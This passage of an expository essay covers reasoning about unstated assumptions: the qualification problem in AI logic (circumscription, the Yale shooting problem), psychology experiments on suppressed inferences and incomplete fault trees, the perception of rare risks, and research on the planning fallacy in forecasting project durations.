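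The reasoner checked only that nothing it already knew ruled out flying, not whether Tweety was a penguin, an ostrich or a bird with a broken wing. This makes the rule usable, because the list of exceptions doesn't have to be complete. It is also a weakness, because the assumption that Tweety flies passes the check at least as easily for someone who has never looked at her as for someone who has examined her.

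Ginsberg and Smith describe how to apply the idea to actions. The reasoner covers every obstacle with one term, "disabled", and assumes that an action is not disabled unless something shows that it is. However, someone still has to specify what disables each action. With *n* separate blocks, each block cannot move to the *n* − 1 places occupied by the others, so the robot needs on the order of *n*² such facts.

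Some researchers prefer to state a few general constraints, such as that no two things can be in the same place. A robot works out the result of an action as if nothing could prevent it, then checks whether the result breaks a constraint.

But a constraint does not determine whether an obstacle blocks an action or the action removes the obstacle. An engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, so either the potato stops the engine from starting or the engine blows the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith remark that a potato in an exhaust nozzle of the space shuttle would surely not prevent takeoff. Someone who knows the machine therefore has to specify which constraints can block which actions.

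### As few abnormalities as possible

McCarthy's own solution was circumscription, which he describes in *Circumscription* as jumping to the conclusion that the only things with a property are those that can be shown to have it. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) uses it to minimise abnormality, so that the reasoner assumes as few things are abnormal as the facts allow.

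Suppose there are two boats, one red and one blue. Let Ab(x) mean that something is wrong with boat x. The reasoner has two rules:

- If not Ab(x), then x can cross the river.
- If x leaks, then Ab(x).

It then looks for the smallest set of abnormal boats that fits what it knows.

| What the reasoner knows | Smallest set of abnormal boats | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about leaks | None | Both boats can cross |
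| The red boat leaks | Red | The blue boat can cross |
| One of the boats leaks | Red, or else blue | At least one boat can cross |

The last row has two smallest sets, with no reason to prefer either. Circumscription then supports only conclusions that hold in both cases, so the reasoner cannot tell which boat to take. This seems right for the boats, but the same kind of tie gives a bad answer when the reasoner has to predict a sequence of events.

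### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed this in 1987 with an example now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred, who is alive at the start. Firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. To infer that the gun is still loaded after the wait, the reasoner also needs a rule that a fact true before an action remains true afterwards, unless that fact is abnormal with respect to the action.

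Everyone expects Fred to die, but the rules allow two stories.

| Action | Expected story | Unwanted story |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun is loaded | The gun is loaded |
| Wait | The gun stays loaded | The gun becomes unloaded (abnormal) |
| Shoot | Fred dies (abnormal) | Fred stays alive |

Fred's death counts as an abnormality because he was alive before the shot and dead after it. Each story has one abnormality that the other lacks, so neither has the smaller set. The reasoner can conclude only that Fred dies or the gun becomes unloaded. Hanks and McDermott found the same problem in default logic.

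The qualification problem has its own version, which Thielscher credits to Vladimir Lifschitz. Someone blocks a car's exhaust and then tries to start the engine. We expect the blocking to work and the engine not to start. But a story in which the blocking mysteriously fails and the engine starts normally requires no more exceptions. Thielscher works through a similar case in which a robot can either glue a block to a table or move it. No action is possible in all the stories that minimize exceptions, so the robot cannot count on being able to do anything.

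One early repair, by Yoav Shoham, was to prefer stories in which abnormal events happen as late as possible. This keeps the gun loaded during the wait, but it fails on Henry Kautz's case of a car that is parked in the morning and gone in the evening, because it implies that the car disappeared at the last possible moment. *Temporal Projection and Explanation* proposes another repair and tests it on the original shooting story and a variant.

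Thielscher's repair is to have the reasoner assume away only those abnormalities that nothing has caused. A shot from a loaded gun would cause Fred's death, but nothing would cause the gun to unload itself, so the reasoner rejects the unwanted story in which it does.

Forecasters can also accept a plan that looks safe only because they have assumed a known hazard will go away before it does any harm. Counting the surprises in the plan will not expose this assumption, but asking what would make the hazard go away might.

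### What people do with an extra condition

To study how people treat unstated conditions, psychologists have added one to a simple argument. *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals* (Byrne, 1989) used an argument about a student who will study late in the library if she has an essay to write. When people were told that she has one, virtually everyone agreed that she will study late. After Byrne added the sentence "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library," only 38% still accepted the conclusion, according to *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*.

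A sentence about having an exam did not have this effect. An exam is another reason to study, whereas a closed library would stop her from going.

In ordinary logic, withholding the conclusion is a mistake, because the conclusion follows from the premises with or without the extra sentence. But the extra sentence suggests that the library might close, so anyone who took the statement about the essay to mean "if she has an essay to write and nothing prevents it" was right to hesitate. Chan and Chua (1994), in *Suppression of Valid Inferences*, argue that the result depends on how people interpret the premises, particularly on how salient each condition is. Neth and Beller (1999), in *How knowledge interferes with reasoning*, replicated the effect with a story about a visitor to the Guggenheim Museum. They also found that people could express their background knowledge in formally correct wording,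 which makes a simple failure of logic a less likely explanation. The 38% should not be read as a fixed rate, since other experimenters found that the answers offered affect the result.

In Byrne's task the experimenter supplies the extra condition, but Denise Cummins and colleagues showed in 1991 that people also supply such conditions themselves. They asked one group to list disabling conditions, circumstances that could stop a cause from having its usual effect, and another group to judge arguments about the same causes. The more disabling conditions the first group listed for a cause, the less willing the second group was to accept the conclusion. For example, it is easier to think of reasons why a car might not start when someone turns the key than why a cut finger might not bleed.

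Background conditions also affect reasoning from effect to cause. *New research on factual and counterfactual conditionals* (Khemlani, 2020) describes work by Orlando Espino and Ruth Byrne on the sentence "If she watered the plants, they bloomed." If the plants did not bloom, it follows that she did not water them. People draw this inference less often if they believe that the plants also needed sun, since a lack of sun could explain why they did not bloom.

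The participants in Byrne's experiment already knew that libraries close, and one sentence was enough to make them use that knowledge. At least some omissions therefore occur because people do not recall what they know, which a well-chosen prompt could correct. However, this evidence comes from short arguments about everyday life, and a prompt cannot help people recall something they never knew. Cummins's result also suggests a risk that her experiments did not test. If people become less confident as they think of more ways for something to fail, those who know little about a system may be confident because they can think of few ways for it to fail.

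### Whether assuming normality is a mistake

Thielscher considers it rational to ignore the potato, because nobody can verify every precondition of an action in the real world. The computer scientist Randall Davis, in *Robustness and Transparency in Intelligent Systems*, takes a similar view of engineering models of a planned space station. Engineers who make no simplifying assumptions are overwhelmed by detail, but any assumption they make may turn out to be wrong. On this view, assuming normal conditions is not a mistake, even when the assumption turns out to be false.

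Much of this defence depends on being able to recover. Dennett thinks people plan sloppily. He suspects they seldom paint themselves into corners because they remember stories about fools who did and keep checking their progress. Someone who has only one attempt and cannot stop halfway loses the benefit of those checks.

McCarthy's distinction between puzzles and life is another reason for caution. By convention, a puzzle's text mentions or implies everything relevant, so the solver of a river-crossing puzzle may infer that there is no bridge if the text doesn't suggest one. Someone at a real river could only hypothesize that there is no bridge. McCarthy therefore calls circumscription a rule of inference in puzzles and a rule of conjecture in life. Engineers apply the puzzle convention to a machine when they assume its specification lists everything relevant.

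The disagreement is largely about whether checking is worth the time and money. If *p* is the probability that a condition fails, *L* the loss if it does and *c* the time or money the check takes, a check that reliably prevents the loss is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose that a blocked exhaust causes one start in a million to fail and delays the driver by an hour. A ten-second inspection before every start would take almost 2,800 hours for each hour it saved. For the first flight of a rocket, *L* is enormous and the engineers make the check only once.

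This calculation works only for conditions that someone has already thought of. For the rest, the reasoner has to rely on the absence of contrary evidence, which is weak support if nobody has looked for any. Assuming normality is therefore not an error in itself, but it becomes one when a mistake would do serious damage that is hard to undo and those involved have skipped a check they could reasonably have made. The Ariane 5 programme made this error when it skipped its ground test.

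### Forgetting that an assumption was made

Sometimes an assumption is acceptable, and the fault lies in forgetting that it was made. The Ariane engineers had a reason for leaving the horizontal bias unprotected, but the source code contained no reference to it. Davis describes a shuttle mission to repair the Solar Max satellite, in which the first attempt to attach to the satellite failed because of undocumented hardware near the attachment point. He suggests that someone may have added the hardware at the last minute without recording it, which would mean the planners were relying on an outdated description.

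The second shuttle flight fits less well. The shuttle's three fuel cells combine hydrogen and oxygen to make electricity and drinking water. Before launch, the meters checking this water for contamination showed a high pH, which controllers treated as a familiar, unexplained anomaly. When gas flow readings also went high, they blamed the sensors. Three hours into the flight, one of the cells began delivering less power. Controllers now suspected flooding, and at 3 hours 25 minutes they asked the crew to test the water by hand, in case the high pH reading was right. An hour later, the crew was still too busy to do the test, and fifteen minutes after that the cell clearly failed.

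The meter had been working correctly. A small particle had blocked a nozzle in the unit that removes water, and the water had backed up into the cell. The controllers remembered that they might be wrong about the meter, since they asked for the test that would have settled it, but the test never happened. Nobody had anticipated that the nozzle could become blocked in this way, so there was probably no conscious assumption about it to forget.

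McCarthy notes that people are often unable to make their own presuppositions explicit. Many early programs treated history as a sequence of separate situations, but none could express this assumption as a statement because it was built into how they worked. Forgetting can explain the loss of assumptions that someone once held consciously, but not the failure to notice assumptions that nobody ever put into words or to test those that people remember.

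### Recording the sign that an assumption is false

A practical remedy is to write down each assumption with an observation that would show it to be false. Davis would compare the recorded assumptions with the current situation to decide when a person should override an automatic system. Entries for the cases above might look like this.

| Assumption | Sign that it is false | Who looks, and when |
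|---|---|---|
| The boat is sound | Water collects in the bottom | The rower, before anyone boards |
| The horizontal bias stays below 32,768 | A simulated flight produces a higher value | The software team, whenever the rocket or its path changes |
| The high pH reading is a meter fault | A manual test also shows a high pH | The crew, before a stated deadline |

The sign has to appear while there is still time to act. "The rocket veers off course" would show that the assumption about the horizontal bias was false, but too late to help. The last column matters in cases like the fuel cell, where everyone knew which test to make. It would be sensible to also state what happens if nobody has looked by the deadline. For example, the controllers could have agreed to treat the meter as correct until someone had tested the water.

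Martin and Thielscher's *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX* describes a system that plans as if its actions will succeed. When an action fails, the system tries to recover by reasoning about the assumptions behind the plan. A person with a written list of assumptions can do the same, starting with the one most likely to have failed.

A list of assumptions cannot include a condition that nobody has thought of, but a record of what should happen can help reveal one. Dennett observes that a robot can be surprised by a glass glued to the shelf only if it expected the glass to come away. It does not need to have thought of glue. Similarly, the blocked nozzle produced an unusual pH reading although nobody had imagined the particle. Forecasters should therefore write down the readings they expect and investigate any departure before blaming the instrument.

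## Listing what can go wrong

Engineers often look for conditions nobody has thought of yet by starting from an accident and working backward. The best-known tool for this is the fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the causes that could produce it. Bell Telephone Laboratories devised it in 1962, and Boeing then applied it to the Minuteman missile. Hegarty's pulley experiments showed that people find it harder to reason from effect to cause than from cause to effect. A fault tree lets them work backward on paper, one step at a time.

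### How to build a fault tree

The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top of a page and lists what could directly cause it in the row below. The analyst then does the same for each cause, stopping at causes that need no further explanation. Symbols called gates show how the causes combine. An OR gate means any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means all of them have to occur.

Suppose a driver will be stranded if the tank is empty, or if the battery is flat and nobody nearby has jump leads. The flat battery and the missing leads go under an AND gate, and that pair goes under an OR gate with the empty tank. If the battery is flat on 1 trip in 100, and nobody nearby has leads on 1 in 5 of those trips, both happen on 1 trip in 500. If the tank is empty on 1 trip in 1,000, the driver will be stranded on about 3 trips in 1,000. Omitting a cause from under an OR gate can only lower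 the estimate, so an analyst who forgets that the starter motor can also fail will get too low a figure, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the mistake.

Analysts can also leave out a cause before they start drawing the tree, when they decide what counts as part of the system. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, requires them to decide where the system ends and how small a part to consider. If a telephone bell is too quiet, the system can be little more than the telephone on the desk, but if there is static on the line, it has to extend much further. Vesely and colleagues advise analysts who lack time or money to draw a narrower boundary and expect less from the result. This is sensible, but readers who see only the finished tree may not know what the analyst left out. For example, a tree drawn around Ariane's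 inertial unit alone would not have included the rocket's trajectory.

In *Risk*, a guide written for a committee of the US National Research Council, Fischhoff writes that engineers commonly use fault trees to organise their thinking and coordinate the design of nuclear and chemical plants. They sometimes also use the trees to estimate how dangerous a plant is, but he warns that these estimates are typically quite imprecise.

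### The car that fails to start

Many lists of causes end with a catch-all, such as "all other problems". In principle, this protects against forgotten causes, because someone who sees that a list leaves out a lot can assign the catch-all a high probability. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people do this, using a fault tree for a car that fails to start.

The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief (such as vandalism), plus the catch-all. Students considered 100 trips delayed because a car would not start and estimated how many delays each branch had caused. One group of 93 saw the full tree, and another group of 29 saw a pruned tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover all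 possibilities.

In *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), students given the pruned tree put the catch-all at 14.0%. If they had allowed for the three missing branches, their figure would have matched the 46.8% that the full-tree group assigned to those branches and the catch-all combined.

| Cause | Full tree | Pruned tree | Full-tree figures rescaled without the missing branches |
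|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | – |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | – |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |

The last column shows the full-tree group's figures with the three missing branches removed and the rest scaled up to total 100%. The pruned-tree students' answers were very close to these. They estimated almost as if cars had no starting or ignition systems, though they all presumably knew that cars have both.

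A third group of 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They assigned 22.7% to the catch-all branch, when the figure should have been 61.1%. Rescaling alone would have given 16.7%, so these students may have sensed that something was missing, as would be expected with the battery left out.

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree put the catch-all at 6.0%. The 16 who saw the tree without starting, ignition and mischief put it at 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. This seems harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to the catch-all branch, while the students moved about 16% with the same tree. The groups of mechanics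 were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start, from any cause, than people who saw the full tree. This error is arguably more dangerous than blaming the battery too much, which will at least lead a driver to carry jump leads. A driver who expects the car to start may not prepare at all.

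People who saw only a branch's name judged it about as troublesome as people who saw its contents. But when people saw the same set of problems as two branches instead of one, for example with the ignition system separated from the distribution system, they attributed about 30% more failures to those problems. Splitting a cause into several branches can therefore make it look more important.

### Why people don't make up for missing branches

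One explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. On this account, the students gave the ignition system too little weight because nothing on the page reminded them of it. Another is that the categories are ambiguous. If the page shows the battery branch but not the starting branch, someone may reasonably count a corroded cable as a battery problem and assign its probability there. People may also assume that an expert drew up the list and included everything important, in which case it is reasonable to give the catch-all branch a low probability.

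Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations. They varied the credibility of the story that accompanied the tree, and separately examined which causes people could generate and how they sorted causes into categories. They identified biased availability as a broad threat to the validity of such estimates, sometimes made worse by ambiguity. Trust is also less likely to be the main explanation because the original instructions described the list as probably incomplete.

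If the problem is that causes do not come to mind, prompting people should help. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found evidence of this in 1988, when they replicated the effect with managers and reduced it by extending the tree. Byrne's library experiment also suggests that prompting helps.

### What experts overlook

Slovic and colleagues also list six ways in which experts overlook or misjudge paths to disaster.

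| What experts fail to consider | Example |
|---|---|
| Human error | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, with poor training and a badly designed control room, repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems |
| The limits of current science | DDT came into wide use before scientists had considered its side effects |
| How the system works as a whole | Designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls |
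| Slow, cumulative effects | Coal mining accidents were well known long before the effects of acid rain on ecosystems |
| People's response to safety measures | Dams and levees encourage building on flood plains, so floods become rarer but average yearly losses rise |
| Common-cause failures | One fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems |

Slovic and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal. They chose the examples after the events, so the table cannot show how often experts make each mistake or whether these are the most common ones. The table is still useful because most of these causes have no obvious place in a tree that an analyst builds from a parts list. For example, an operator's misunderstanding or a new housing estate behind a levee would not appear as a defect in any part.

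### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a more general account of why wording matters. They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and may therefore give different probabilities to the same event under different descriptions. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true and B is not is

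P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for the two descriptions.

Suppose a driver wonders whether the battery or something else has stopped the car. If the battery has a support of 6 and "something else" has 2, the driver will give the battery a probability of 6/8, or 75%. Someone then replaces "something else" with "the fuel, the ignition or something else". The new description covers the same possibilities, but if its support rises to 4, the battery's probability falls to 6/10, or 60%.

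Replacing a general description with its parts is called unpacking. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* gives two reasons why unpacking could add support. In a trial, for example, someone considering alternatives to a guilty verdict may have forgotten that the jury might fail to agree, and a description that mentions a hung jury will remind them. Even if they had remembered, naming the possibility makes it more salient. The theory also holds that the parts' separate support adds up to at least the support for the whole, so their judged probabilities can add up to more than the judged probability of the whole, which Tversky and Koehler call subadditivity.

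The theory fits the car study well, since a catch-all branch is a description with nearly everything packed inside it. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, tested the theory on people who use a catch-all branch in their work. When police search for someone lost in a forest, the planners divide the search area into segments and estimate the probability that the person is in each one. They also give some probability to the "rest of the world", everywhere outside the area. According to Hill, the most common reason searchers fail to find someone in reasonable time is that the person has left the area and the planners have been too slow to extend it.

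Hill asked 32 men with experience of planning searches about a fictional deer hunter missing in an area of 29 square kilometres. Everyone first estimated the probability that he was outside the area. Half then considered five segments within the area, while the other half considered five ways he could have left it. The average estimate rose from 19% to 22% among those who considered how he could have left, and fell from 16% to 14% among the others.

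The difference between these changes is statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 men raised their estimate for the possibility they had unpacked. Some may also have taken the request for a second estimate as a hint to change the first. Hill found no sign that the more experienced planners were less susceptible, which is less encouraging than the results with mechanics.

A low starting estimate for the rest of the world can still delay a wider search, and the lost person may not survive the delay. Planners revise their probabilities by Bayes' theorem after each unsuccessful search. Suppose that one sweep of the whole search area has a 70% chance of finding a person who is there. If the planners start with a 25% chance that the person is outside the area, one unsuccessful sweep should raise it to 53%. If they start at 10%, the first sweep raises it only to 27%, and a second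 raises it to 55%.

### When unpacking lowers the estimate

Support theory suggests that people should take a danger at least as seriously when more of its causes are listed. But in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that adding typical examples to a description did not change its judged probability, and adding untypical ones lowered it. In related work, students judged death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than death from "a natural cause", although the phrases mean the same thing. Sloman and colleagues conclude that support theory in its existing form cannot explain such results.

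One possible explanation is that people who read "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" think mainly of causes like asthma and flu and forget about heart disease. Another, from *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011), is that a longer description is harder to process, and people seem to take this difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. The paper's six studies found that unpacking can often make an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind.

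These results are compatible with the car study. The branches that Fischhoff and colleagues removed included major causes of failure, and students who saw them blamed starting and ignition for about a third of all failures. Naming a major cause that the reader has overlooked probably raises the estimate, while naming a minor or obvious one may do nothing or lower it. Adding far-fetched entries to make a risk analysis look thorough could therefore make the risk seem smaller. For example, a boating safety leaflet that warned of waterspouts "and other hazards" might leave its readers less worried about leaks.

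### Rare dangers that people overrate

This may seem to conflict with the common observation that people worry too much about rare dangers. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) provide some of the best-known evidence in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters to compare 106 pairs of causes of death in the United States, drawn from a list of 41. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members knew that strokes killed more. On average, the students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which actually killed about 20 times as many.

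In another study, people were told that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated deaths from other causes. They put deaths from tornadoes at 564, when the true figure was about 99, and from strokes at 7,109, when it was about 209,100. In general, they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. When the researchers gave another group the 1,000 annual deaths from electrocution as a starting point instead, most estimates fell, some by a factor of about five. Imprecise guessing would also produce part of the pattern, because people have little room to underestimate a cause that kills almost nobody. But it cannot explain why people overestimated some causes more than others that were equally rare. Drama seems to be part of the reason, since tornadoes and floods were among the most overestimated causes,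 while diabetes, asthma and emphysema, which kill one person at a time, were among the most underestimated.

Newspapers may contribute to this. Barbara Combs and Slovic found that two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The newspapers' coverage correlated with people's estimates at about 0.70. Slovic and colleagues note that readers could also influence coverage, since editors may cover what readers already think is important.

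Lichtenstein and colleagues left obscure and unfamiliar causes off their list, so every danger on it had a name and most had a familiar story. The study therefore shows how people judge rare dangers that someone has pointed out to them, while the car study shows how they treat causes that nobody has mentioned. People don't overrate every rare danger that is named for them. Lightning, which kills few people, was on the list, yet it was among the causes that people underrated most relative to others of similar frequency.

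How people learn about a danger also affects how likely they treat it as being. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned about it by drawing outcomes. Those who read the odds tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who drew outcomes chose as if rare outcomes were less likely. Small samples are part of the reason. If an outcome occurs once in ten draws on average, someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing it.

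Everyday experience is often a sample of this kind. Slovic and colleagues put the chance of a disabling injury at about 1 in 100,000 for each car trip, but about 1 in 3 over 50 years of driving. A careless driver can therefore make thousands of trips without an accident and take this as proof of skill. Slovic and colleagues also cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated recent floods as the worst that could happen.

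People tend to overrate a rare condition when someone has described it vividly, and to underrate it when they rely on their own uneventful experience. A condition that nobody has identified gets no estimate of its own and only adds, usually too little, to the estimate for the catch-all branch. Overrating and underrating can occur in the same meeting. An engineer who explains each way that buried nuclear waste could escape, and why each is improbable, may alarm an audience that had never heard of most of them, while feeling reassured by having dealt with everything on the list. The overflow on Ariane 5 had been identified as a possibility, but it was undramatic, and no Ariane 4 flight had ever produced one.

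### Reading someone else's list

Anyone judging a list of possible failures should write down a few they can think of before reading it, because afterwards the listed causes will come to mind more easily than the missing ones. They should then check what the author counted as part of the system. Causes involving operators, neighbouring equipment or the weather are easy to leave out without saying so, and the table of expert oversights above is a reasonable place to start looking for them.

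How an author divides up the causes also needs checking. If software has five entries and maintenance has one, readers will probably blame software too much. A simple correction is to merge the five into one before comparing software with maintenance. Vivid and dull entries both need a check on how often the event has actually happened, especially a dull entry dismissed only because nobody on the project has ever seen it.

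The catch-all branch is harder to judge. An author who leaves it out is implicitly claiming that the list is complete. If it is included, the reader should ask how the author chose its size, because many people seem to assign it whatever is left after they have estimated the named causes. One test is to give a knowledgeable colleague the list with its largest branch removed. If the colleague's figure for "all other problems" is about the same as the author's, the author's figure is probably a poor measure of how much is missing.

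## Forecasting how long a project will take

People usually estimate when a thesis or a bridge will be finished by picturing the planned steps in order, judging how long each should take and adding up the times. The total is how long the project would take if nothing went wrong.

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Department of Defense, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take even after missing many earlier schedules. They called this error the planning fallacy, and published a paper also titled *Intuitive Prediction* in 1979. A forecaster whose project runs late has committed the fallacy only if they knew that similar projects had run late and still believed that this one would not. A couple whose first kitchen renovation runs late may simply have lacked information.

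Kahneman and Tversky blame underestimates on an "internal approach", now usually called the inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of the case at hand. The alternative, the outside view, bases the forecast on how long similar projects usually take. Unlike a fault tree, it lets forecasters allow for unforeseen conditions without being able to name them, because the record of past projects already includes any delays such conditions caused.

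### Theses and bicycle repairs

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. On average, the students expected to need another 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. That average leaves out four who still had not submitted two semesters later. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and only 48.7% had finished by then.

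Although the students were bad at predicting how long they would take, those who expected to take longer than their classmates generally did (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77).

A thesis is an unusual task, so Buehler and colleagues also asked students about everyday jobs such as fixing a bicycle or writing to a friend. These took 9.2 days instead of the predicted 5.0. School assignments took 10.7 days instead of 5.8, and only 37% of them were done on time, although the students had been 74% certain on average that they would be. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the others, so the students were probably not just trying to look good.

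In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Plans made up 71% of their thoughts, possible problems 3% and past problems 1%. They were running a model, as people do with the door buzzer, and it contained only one course of events. But the study does not establish that these thoughts caused the error. Students who mentioned their past were not significantly more likely to finish on time, but so few mentioned it that the comparison is weak.

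### Imagining trouble

If people are late because they picture only success, picturing failure should help. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues tested this in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000). They asked students to describe how they would complete an assignment. Some wrote a realistic scenario, some a best case and some a worst case. Everyone then predicted when they would actually finish.

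| Scenario | Problems named, on average | Final prediction, in days before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.13 | 1.51 |
| Realistic | 0.48 | 1.06 |
| Worst case | 5.85 | 1.37 |

Students who had just described almost six things that could go wrong were not significantly less hopeful in their final predictions than students who had described almost none. On average, the students finished right at the deadline.

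In a later experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues varied plausibility separately, using scenarios about filing a tax return, and found that believable bad scenarios had no more effect on people's predictions than unbelievable ones. This weakens one defence of the students, that nobody should adopt a worst case as a best estimate because it is improbable by design. Outside raters did find the worst-case scenarios less plausible, but in two of the experiments, the dates people attached to their gloomier scenarios were more accurate than those they attached to their cheerful ones.

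*Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) cites other research in which thinking about obstacles sometimes lengthened predictions and sometimes made no difference. Newby-Clark and colleagues studied only individuals with deadlines, and they mention that the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell reportedly succeeded with a much more formal kind of scenario analysis.

Still, imagining problems is evidently not enough; someone also has to add time for them to the schedule. The same caution applies to the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. If a schedule comes with a long list of risks, a reader should check whether any of the dates would be different without it.

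### Many small delays

Plans also run late for a mathematical reason. Kahneman and Tversky point out that a building is finished on time only if materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. A problem with any one of these is unlikely, but the chance of at least one problem may be substantial, and people's intuitions do not adequately reflect this.

If a project has *n* steps and each has a probability *p* of delay, the probability of at least one delay is

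1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a project has 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of delay, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A planner who correctly judges that each step will probably go well can therefore still be wrong to expect the whole project to avoid delay.

Suppose each of the 20 steps normally takes one week, but takes five weeks if something goes wrong. The steps follow one another.

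| Steps delayed | Probability | Duration of the project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 20 weeks |
| One | 37.7% | 24 weeks |
| Two | 18.9% | 28 weeks |
| Three or more | 7.5% | 32 weeks or longer |

The plan would say 20 weeks, because one week is the most likely duration of every step. The average is 24 weeks.

This calculation assumes that a delay in one step doesn't change the chance of a delay in another. Suppose instead that all 20 steps rely on the same supplier, who has a 5% chance of delaying every step and otherwise delays none. The chance of any delay is then only 5%, but a delayed project takes 100 weeks. The average duration is 24 weeks in both cases. Shared causes therefore replace frequent small overruns with rare, very large ones, which a planner with a record of only a few projects may never have seen.

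Steps that run side by side cause a different problem, because the project has to wait for the slowest one. If four teams all have to finish before a product can launch, and each has an even chance of being ready by 1 June, the chance that all four will be ready by then is only about 6%. This figure also assumes that the teams' finishing times are independent.

Many planners add extra time for delays. Kahneman and Tversky think this is rarely enough, because the adjusted estimate stays too close to the original.

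### Planning differently

Some researchers have tried to improve the plan itself by having people break a task into smaller parts, which should expose forgotten steps. Wiese and colleagues report mixed evidence that this works. It seems to help less when the task has few parts or the parts are easy, and asking people for a detailed, concrete plan can make them more optimistic.

Wiese and colleagues tested backward planning, in which people start from the finished task and work back to the present. In one experiment, students imagined having from 2 p.m. until 8 p.m. to get ready for a dinner date and listed their preparations in chronological order, in reverse or in any order they liked. Backward planners predicted later finishing times in all four experiments. Only the fourth compared predictions with actual completion times, and it found that backward planners were less biased. This result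 is encouraging, but one comparison is limited evidence for a technique that project managers already recommend.

Another option is to change what people do instead of what they predict. In an overview for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler suggests committing to do specific parts of a task at specific times. People who do this are more likely to carry out their plans, so the original forecast has a better chance of coming true.

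Wiese and colleagues distinguish performance time, the hours spent on a task, from completion time, the date when it is done. People seem to be more biased about completion time, which also depends on interruptions, competing work and procrastination. In one study by Buehler and colleagues, assignments with a deadline were due in 12.9 days on average. Students expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, though the work itself presumably did not take twice as long as expected.

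In an experiment reported in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), one group predicted how long some tasks would take and another group did them. Predicted and actual times did not differ significantly for people working alone. People working with an AI assistant took longer than predicted, and the assistant saved time only on the difficult tasks. Experience may help people judge their own working speed fairly well, but less so when they change how they work.

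### Asking someone else

Outsiders may make less hopeful forecasts than the people doing the work. Buehler and colleagues gave observers some information about students who had to complete a computer exercise. The students predicted they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers thought more about obstacles and past performance, but they overestimated the time and were no more accurate than the students.

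Observers can also be too easily swayed by what they read. Newby-Clark and colleagues showed observers the scenarios about tax returns. Those who read a cheerful scenario predicted that its writer would file about 22 days before the deadline, while those who read a gloomy one predicted 6 days. Their predictions differed even though they knew that the experimenters had told each writer which kind to produce.

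Field data from betting are another reason for caution. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 questions that users of Manifold, a play-money betting site, had asked about their own futures. A typical question might be "Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?" The final prices implied that 49.4% of the outcomes would happen, but 45.0% did, a gap of 4.4 points. The gap was 0.9 points for questions about outside events, posted by other users.

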